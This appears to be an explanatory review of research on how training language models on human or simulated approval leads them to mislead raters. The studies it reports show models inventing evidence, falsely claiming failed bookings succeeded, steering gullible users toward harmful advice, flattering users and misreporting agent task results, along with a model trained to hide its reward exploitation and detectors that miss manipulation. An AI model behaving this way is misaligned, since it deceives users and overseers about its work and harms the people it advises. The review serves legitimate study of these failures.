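For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF with two different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Their raters usually tried two or three simple tests on a program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as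 high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

The researchers then hired 45 people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The raters earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
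|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance on these questions.

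Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors after the model was trained, though they put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version kept to one answer and supported it with plausible statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while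 the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

### A reward model that hadn't read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the training code made misleading almost the only way to earn reward.

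On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could favour a convincing argument but couldn't check it. The language model did receive the story, but the code cut it off at about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged that it wasn't in 86–88% of cases. When they reran the original training, the language model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

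They then repaired the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both networks the whole story, switching to a newer model that could take in that much text, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they took the restored text out again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the whole story therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompting.

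Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as deliberate, because real raters often can't read everything either. Chandna's team replies that Wen's paper never mentions this and that a company would treat it as a bug. Both sides have a point. A rater with three minutes and a long passage is in a similar position to the reward model, but few developers would choose to train a model on questions it can't answer.

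A reward model without the story is like a laptop user who never checks the specification, and so gives the false reassurance a 5 and the true reply a 3. Once the reward model could check answers against the story, correct answers scored higher and the language model learned to give them.

Wen and colleagues had run a control that bears on the criticism but doesn't settle it on the reading task. They trained models directly on true correctness. This raised correctness, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they did with ordinary RLHF. They concluded that the other models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the training reward was flawed. But on the reading task, the control replaced a judge that didn't have the story with one that always had the correct answer, so it can't show how much of the effect came from ordinary human weaknesses and how much from the missing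 story.

The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and it may have defended those more persuasively than before. They also did no retraining on the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and each program was limited to 384 tokens, which they suggest encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Their criticism therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results, but the programming reward came from two easy tests, not from a model of human approval.

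### What raters can't see

In the model by Lang and colleagues, a rater who sees only part of a run $\vec{s}$ scores it at $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of its true return $G$. The error can go either way:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})) \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates the run, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. With bars for averages, it follows that

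$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

By this equation, a policy that looks best but isn't must increase the rater's overestimation (deceptive inflation), sacrifice true return to reduce underestimation (overjustification), or do both. Here are some made-up numbers for the assistant that installs graphics drivers:

| What the assistant does | True return | Apparent return | Failure |
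|---|---|---|---|
| Works well and keeps brief logs | 6 | 5 | none |
| Hides its error messages | 4 | 6 | deceptive inflation |
| Works less and writes long logs | 5.5 | 5.5 | overjustification |

RLHF favours hiding the errors. If a filter blocked that, RLHF would favour the long logs, although the rater judges those perfectly accurately. Accurate ratings of the winning policy therefore don't prove that training has found the best policy.

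Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues show that developers who know exactly how a rater forms beliefs from observations can sometimes infer the true return from the ratings, up to a constant. In other cases, the ratings fit several different returns, and a policy that is best for one may do very badly on another. Lang and colleagues also assume, optimistically by their own account, that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs.

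Wen's raters, by contrast, could see the whole output but lacked time to check it. An experiment with simulated users matched the theory more closely.

### Simulated users and a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose safety training kept it almost entirely harmless in most of their settings. They had it talk to the simulated users, retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst feedback, and repeated the cycle.

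In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The other three settings involved personal advice and politics. Some users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal. They liked replies that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to give such replies. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with users who asked political questions, however extreme their views.

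The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when just 2% did so, the chatbot learned to give bad advice to those users and proper advice to nearly everyone else. It recognised them from background descriptions, which usually implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot also learned to target users when the descriptions differed in other ways.

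Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice but improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original.

The researchers also had another model discard harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making one. This also avoided bad feedback and was harder to detect.

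### How much simulated users can show

The researchers' instructions made the simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward them. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setting unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

The experiment does show how training responds if such users exist. The 2% result makes this more relevant to real products, because the effect doesn't require most users to be easy to exploit. But the chatbot must still recognise those who are, and a real conversation may give weaker clues than a written description of the user's character.

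Williams and colleagues cited Wen's experiment as evidence that real people can be misled in similar ways. That support is weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulated study, later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment. The critique distinguishes user feedback from paid annotators' feedback. A model may have a good deal of information about a user, but it usually has none about the annotator who will rate its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

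Chandna and colleagues, despite their doubts about Wen's experiment, say that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is evidence from real users. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that adding a reward based on users' clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

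Users' clicks had helped to train the model, and similar feedback then helped to convince OpenAI to release it. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

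OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalise flattery that people come to regret. But if training rewarded each reply for a user's satisfaction months later, it would also reward replies that made the user easier to satisfy, which is the multi-step incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

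The episode involved real people and a widely used product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of the clicks. It is better evidence that approval can reward flattery than that it teaches models to defend false answers. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could supply the kind of clues the simulated chatbot used to pick out users.

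### Habit or aim

Training on approval might give a model a habit, such as a confident tone, because confident replies scored well. It might also produce a model that predicts what a rater will believe and chooses its words to create that belief. During training, the two models could write the same replies.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people are too quick to assume that a trained network aims at reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which doesn't by itself make the network value reward. A network rewarded for eating pizza becomes more likely to do whatever led it to the pizza, but it may never develop any interest in the reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

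Turner later specified that he meant a family of training methods that includes PPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used. When PPO reinforces a reply with an invented statistic, the model becomes more likely to write such replies, but the update contains no instruction to make raters believe anything.

Some critics on AI alignment forums think this supports only the weaker conclusion that training doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues reward. They also point to systems that learn to predict future reward and use the predictions to choose their actions. Others argue that training selects for whatever scores well. A fixed habit works on some raters and fails on others, while a model that could predict what each rater would believe would score well with all of them. Enough training on varied raters might therefore favour an aim over a fixed habit, although nobody knows how much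 would be enough.

The chatbot in Williams's experiment could have learned to tailor its advice to the user without aiming to mislead anyone. It had trained on users described as gullible and users described as independent, so it could have learned a separate habit for each without working out what either would believe. Similarly, the researchers had retrained the chatbot in the booking setting with the filter in place, so training could have produced the change from lying to discouragement without the chatbot looking for a new tactic.

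A better test would use situations unlike those in training. Suppose the laptop adviser has learned to give false reassurance. If this is only a habit, it should continue even when users say they will check the specification before rating. If the adviser aims at high ratings, it should tell those users the truth and keep lying to the rest. Neither Wen nor Williams ran this test. Williams and colleagues did find that harmful behaviour often spread from one setting to another, but a general habit of pleasing people could also explain that.

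They also let the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It sometimes planned to manipulate a user but nearly always claimed that this was for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading the situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so these passages can't establish intent.

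Wen and colleagues examined their programming model with a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it on a secret cue, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with ordinary RLHF. This result is consistent with the RLHF model having habits and no hidden plan, but also with the probe failing to transfer from one model to the other.

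Researchers have also built a model with something like an aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model they had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Other researchers can use it to test methods for finding hidden objectives. It shows that a language model can behave this way, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary approval training would produce the same behavior, because its developers trained it to have this objective on purpose.

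If a confident tone is a habit, developers can collect better ratings and train it away. But a model that misleads raters on purpose could find a new way to do so as soon as they started checking for the old one, without further training.

### Models that try to change minds

An aim of this kind would be dangerous only if models could change people's beliefs, and two studies from 2026 show that they can when told to. The researchers gave existing models their goals in written instructions and did not train them on approval, so the results show what models are able to do but not what RLHF teaches them.

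*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. On policy and investments, the conversations generally changed beliefs more than the cards did. The results for supplements were mixed, and one version of the model strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did.

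In the policy experiments, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a hidden goal. But the two models did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had hidden goals, such as making the user more dependent on it or selling them something. The researchers measured people's beliefs before and after the conversations, and similarly found that the results of automatic manipulation detectors didn't correlate with how far beliefs had moved. Language models' direct predictions of the change were moderately accurate, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

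If recognisable tactics don't account for how far people's beliefs move, removing those tactics from training data may leave much of the influence in place. Developers would have to measure what people believe before and after reading a reply, and check whether the new belief is true.

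## Approval of a reply and success at the task

People who ask an assistant for help usually want more than to believe something true. For example, a customer who asks a shop's chatbot to change an order wants the order changed. *Task success* is whether the answer, or the state of the world at the end, meets the task's requirements, judged by a check independent of the rater's opinion, such as looking up the order in the shop's database or running a program against tests. *Reply approval* is the score a rater gives a reply, or a whole conversation, for how helpful or satisfying it was.

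Approval and success can differ because the rater lacks evidence, as when the laptop user believes the false reassurance. They can also differ because the result comes after the rating. A rater may approve of advice to apologise to a friend on Saturday, but the apology may go badly, and nobody could have checked that when rating the advice.

The user may also have wanted something other than completion. Someone who asks an agent to find a suitable laptop but not to buy it yet will be annoyed if it buys one. A check for a purchase would record a success, but the user's low rating would be closer to the reply's true value.

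To learn whether approval is informative about success, one compares two failure rates:

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{approved}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{failed})$$

If approved and unapproved conversations fail at the same rate, a rater's approval doesn't help predict whether the task succeeded. A high failure rate among approved conversations isn't enough to show this, because a bad agent fails often whether or not raters approve.

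### Satisfied readers and unchanged orders

Companies that build customer-service agents often choose between versions by having one language model play the customers and another grade the conversations. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this practice at Amazon. They ran 25 agent configurations, each a language model at a particular randomness setting, and collected about 3,700 conversations. The agents handled retail and airline requests from a public benchmark, using tools that read and change a database. Task success depended mainly on whether the database ended up as the task required.

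Three people also read 150 conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only what a customer would have seen, and didn't know which agent had written the replies or whether the task had succeeded. The panel's combined rating was at least 5 for 40 conversations, and the task had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). It had failed in 86 of all 150 conversations (57.3%), so by this measure the panel's satisfaction did not predict success.

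The 57.5% estimate is rough because it comes from only 40 satisfying conversations. Its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 71%, so satisfaction could have been mildly informative about success. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is better evidence. It was −0.147, which makes a strong positive link unlikely.

In one failed conversation, a simulated customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck polyester shirt. The agent said it had made both changes. The customer ended the chat satisfied, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, but it had left one pending order unchanged.

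Bodhwani and colleagues also had the panel rate one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under twelve settings, four of which deliberately crippled it. One of the four stopped the agent after six steps, so it completed no tasks, yet the panel gave that setting an average of 4.64, the second highest of the twelve. The panel gave the other three crippled settings lower averages than any working one. Those three also capped the length of each reply, and a reader can probably spot a reply that breaks off more easily than a missing change to a database.

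The panel's instructions probably widened the gap between approval and success. Raters were told to judge the feeling of being served and warned that an agent could feel great to deal with without solving the problem. They scored perceived helpfulness separately, and the agent had failed at the task in 63.3% of the conversations they rated helpful. But the five scores they gave each conversation were closely correlated, so the helpfulness score may have measured little more than how pleasant the conversation was.

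Language models simulated the customers, and the panellists read conversations they hadn't taken part in, so nobody in the study had an order at stake. A real customer might open the order page before rating the chat, and Bodhwani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested live customers. Their result applies to raters who see only the conversation and have no reason to look further.

### A judge that saw the tool calls

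The researchers compared two kinds of AI judge on the 25 agents. One played a shopper who had just finished the chat and saw only the visible messages. The other played an operations supervisor and saw the customer's goal and every tool call.

| Rater | What it was asked to judge | Failed, among approved | Failed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | how the service felt | 57.5% | 57.3% |
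| AI shopper | how the service felt | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| AI supervisor | whether the agent followed policy and resolved the task | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The chance of failure fell by half when the supervisor approved. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not its capability. That may be right, but the shopper and the supervisor also answered different questions. A shopper who saw the tool calls might still have rated how the service felt, and a supervisor who didn't see them might still have become suspicious of an agent that claimed too much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask both judges the same question and vary only what they see.

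Raters sometimes give high scores to failed work even when the evidence of failure is in front of them. The supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although the log showed what the agent had and hadn't changed. In a separate set of 50 mathematics lessons, a tutor explained that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. A human rater gave that lesson 10 out of 10, even though the working was on the screen. Human raters gave 31 of the 50 lessons 8 or more, and 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer.

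### Good rankings and unreliable close calls

A judge that is often wrong about single conversations can still rank agents well, because averaging over many conversations removes much of the noise. Bodhwani and colleagues ranked the 25 agents by the supervisor's average scores, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success. But the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, compared with 0.9% of pairs further apart.

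A simple model shows how both results can hold. Write an agent's average score as

$$G = a + bR + e$$

where $R$ is its success rate, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $e$ is everything else that moves the score, such as style, the judge's biases and luck. The judge prefers the worse of two agents when the difference in $e$ is larger than $b$ times the difference in $R$. With agents of very different ability, $bR$ dominates. With near-equals, $e$ often decides.

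Three agents from the study illustrate this.

| Agent | Task success | Supervisor's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 28% | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.62 |
| Opus 4.6 | 84% | 5.03 |

Between Mistral Small and Opus 4.6, the score rises by about 0.055 points for each extra percentage point of success. Opus's success rate is seven percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, so Opus should score about 0.4 points higher. The judge instead put GPT-5.4 ahead by 0.6 points, so GPT-5.4 gained about one point from something other than success. That gain put GPT-5.4 above Opus, but a gain of the same size would still leave Mistral Small far below Opus.

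The measured success rates also have standard errors of about three or four percentage points for most agents, so in some close pairs the agent with the higher rate may not be better. The 31% error rate has an interval from about 12% to 50%, and the upper end is no better than a coin toss. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to put the same pairs in the wrong order. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close to separate cut the error to 14.8%, but left at least half of the close pairs unranked.

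Close pairs matter because a developer choosing between this month's version and last month's is usually comparing two nearly equal versions. If the developer trains or tunes the agent to raise the score, improvements in $e$ count as much as improvements in $R$. The effects of training on user feedback described earlier can begin this way.

### Ratings at delivery and after verification

GAUGE's raters never saw what had happened to the order. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed simulated users the result and asked them to rate again. It tested nine models as agents operating a web browser on 74 tasks, such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer. A language model played each user from a profile that included details such as age, income and time pressure. This simulated user put the task in that person's own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the work when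 the agent delivered it. If the task changed something on a website, the simulated user then saw what had changed.

An automatic check of the website found that the agent had failed in 800 runs of this kind. The simulated users thought the task was done in 56% of those runs at delivery, and in 27% after seeing the site. Seeing the missing evidence thus removed about half of the mistaken approval.

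Some of the remaining approval may have been justified. In the hiring task, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, which the check recorded as a failure, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. Among 343 runs that changed a website and scored below the run with the original instruction, 138 ended when the agent stopped at the user's request. The user judged the task done in 62% of these.

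In the other 205 runs, users also gave higher ratings when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, averaging 3.47 compared with 3.13 when it didn't. They judged the task done in 55% of the runs with a misreport and 41% of those without. The researchers didn't vary the reports while holding the work fixed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of these differences in approval.

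Success didn't guarantee approval either. When the agent met every requirement of a task, it got the top rating 62.7% of the time if a simulated person had put the request in their own words, and 84.1% of the time if it had received the benchmark's own instruction. The personal requests often contained wishes that the checks didn't cover. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed specification mixes up how well an agent works with how far the user's wishes depart from that specification.

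### Finished tasks and unmet needs

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such wishes separately from task success. They gave simulated users private needs, such as wanting a hint before an answer, and had 20 models help these users with coding, mathematics, travel and three other kinds of task. A language model then judged whether the assistant had met the needs the user expressed.

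In 4,594 coding conversations, the program passed its tests and the user had at least one need that could be scored. The assistant left a need partly or wholly unmet in 43.8% of these conversations. One assistant wrote a correct program and worked through a correct example, but wrongly explained what a subtraction in the program removed from the count. A user who wanted to understand that step would have had good reason to mark the reply down.

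Mathematics tutoring shows the same problem more clearly. Tutors scored an average of 86.6 for meeting the help preferences of students who wanted a demonstration, but 75.3 for students who wanted a hint first. The gap was still 11.3 points on problems where every conversation reached a correct conclusion. In one case, a student asked for a hint and the tutor set up the whole problem, leaving only the arithmetic. Checking the final answer wouldn't reveal that the student lost the chance to work out the setup.

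In the travel tasks, the success measure could reward the wrong behaviour because it required the assistant to record a choice. One assistant recorded a rental car that the user had asked it to keep provisional, and got full marks for the task but none for the user's needs. Another confirmed with the user before recording the car and got full marks for both. When a different user wanted to postpone a choice, the assistant that agreed met both of the user's needs but scored zero for the task.

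Meeting every need a client expresses can make an answer worse. In a finance conversation, a client objected to a recommendation to use put options, contracts that give the right to sell at a set price. The client offered no new facts, but GPT-6 Astra withdrew the recommendation. Its score on an expert's marking scheme fell from 64.8 to 53.4, while it got full credit for meeting all three of the client's needs. On the same question, models initially gave the experts' preferred recommendation in 17 answers and withdrew it in 16 of those cases after the client objected. Deng and colleagues caution that the marking scheme has one fixed answer and doesn't prove that every alternative is bad advice.

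Deng and colleagues wrote the needs, and a language model applied the scoring rules, so the needs scores can't show how satisfied real users would have been. They are better evidence that a task check can leave out something a user asked for. A low rating on a task that passed the check may therefore be a better judgment than the check's.

### Thumbs-up from real users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that real users approve of some conversations that could harm them. Its main analysis used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm that strangers are persecuting the user, or write every message in a courtship. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation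 in a thousand.

The researchers took more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and compared the share of thumbs-up in flagged conversations with the share overall.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | above average | well below average |
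| Actions | above average | well below average |

Judging by the bottom two rows, users seem to withdraw their approval once they recognise harm. In the main sample, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. They can approve of the conversation that created it for as long as the belief lasts, as the laptop user does until the program fails to start.

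That explanation is plausible, but the difference in ratings partly results from how the researchers identified these cases. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included regret, and a person who says they regret taking advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of distorted belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which pleased users make. The classifiers therefore sorted conversations partly by users' attitudes before anyone compared the ratings.

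Several other things could affect the comparison. The data include only conversations that users chose to rate, and each rating applies to the whole conversation, so it can't be traced to a particular reply. People may also give higher ratings when they ask Claude for help with a personal crisis than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, although Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in every subject area. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

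The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies, and used the model's scores to choose among them. Choosing from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The scores didn't reflect the apparent preference in users' clicks, but they didn't counteract it either.

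### Advice about a quarrel

Randomised experiments can provide the comparison that the Claude data lacks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomly assigned 2,405 people in the United States to advice that either took their side in a personal conflict or didn't. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people on an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In a third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict of their own.

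Participants rated the sycophantic advice about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Their stated likelihood of returning for similar advice was 13% higher in the two experiments that tested different tones and live chat. But they also became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Change caused by sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
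|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical advice, compared with 50% after the sycophantic advice.

Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so differences between them can't readily explain these results. The same replies raised approval and lowered the willingness to make amends. The lower willingness is a failure only if the person should have made amends. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict supports the view that they should have, although it reflects the norms of one online community. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have been right.

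The experiments also had no neutral adviser for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as taking their side. The size of the differences therefore reflects both affirmation and criticism, and some of the lower ratings may just reflect a dislike of being criticized.

A rater can trust an adviser less and rate it lower but still adopt its view. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated the same text lower when told that an AI had written it instead of a person, but the sycophantic version shifted their judgments just as much under either label. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair.

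The researchers asked participants about their intentions soon after the advice. They didn't find out who later apologised, or whether participants would have rated the advice as highly once they knew how the quarrel ended.

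## Rating before or after the outcome is known

People who get advice about a quarrel might rate it differently once the quarrel is over. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether training should use the later rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight ratings, which raters give after seeing what came of a reply. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose foresight ratings, which raters give to each step before anyone knows the result.

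### Two values for one conversation

Liang and colleagues, all at Princeton, start from the claim that advice is worth only what comes of the user's later decisions. Let a conversation end at step $k$. Its utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, $\theta$ stands for the user's preferences, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $N$ sets how far ahead to look. Write $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s,z)$ for the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The two values are then

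$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)]$$

In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the user's own belief $b$, which the conversation has just shaped, while in the hindsight value it comes from $P^W$, the belief of a separate world model that predicts what will happen. Both keep $z$ inside $EU$ because the reply's worth includes its effect on what the user goes on to do.

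For the laptop question, suppose that buying a laptop that runs the program is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The false reassurance leaves the user 90% sure that the laptop will run the program, so its foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The true reply leads to no purchase, so its value is 0. A more confident tone that made the user 99% sure would raise the false reply's value to 0.98. But under a world model that gives the laptop a 5% chance of running the program, the false reply's value is $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$, however sure the user is.

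This works only if the world model doesn't receive the adviser's claims, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. They argue that the adviser has no incentive to distort even an inaccurate world model's predictions, because it can't influence them. They are right, but errors in those predictions can still reward the wrong reply. If the world model wrongly gave the laptop a 60% chance, the false reassurance would score 0.2, more than the truthful reply.

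### The marketplace experiment

To test the idea, the researchers simulated a shop with a chatbot. A customer wanted a product such as a television and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three options. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. It judged either straight after the decision or after learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train much smaller chatbots.

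True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

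| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern. When the chatbot's own small model served as the world model, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12.

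The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the item met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
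| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row should worry a developer who collects ratings on the spot, because it gives almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The difference in the second row is less surprising, because participants had learned the fact that largely determines true utility, and their second rating was bound to follow true utility fairly closely. They also chose from fixed questions, read answers generated in advance and had no need for the product.

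The training used no human ratings. As a check, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios, a small sample, to 30 people. In every scenario, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated judge.

Marketplace training also changed how Llama-3-8B performed on unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented content, accuracy on question answering was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training on hindsight ratings. Average accuracy on TrustLLM's hallucination tasks was 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order. A measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with hindsight ratings.

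### What the rater gets to see

Most of these experiments used *partial* hindsight, in which the customer learns about the item they bought but not about the others. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Its racks did adjust, so the outcome didn't reveal that the cheaper model had them too. The purchase still scores $770/950 \approx 0.81$ by the paper's formula.

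Liang and colleagues present this as a failure and acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater the full information, but real customers rarely have it.

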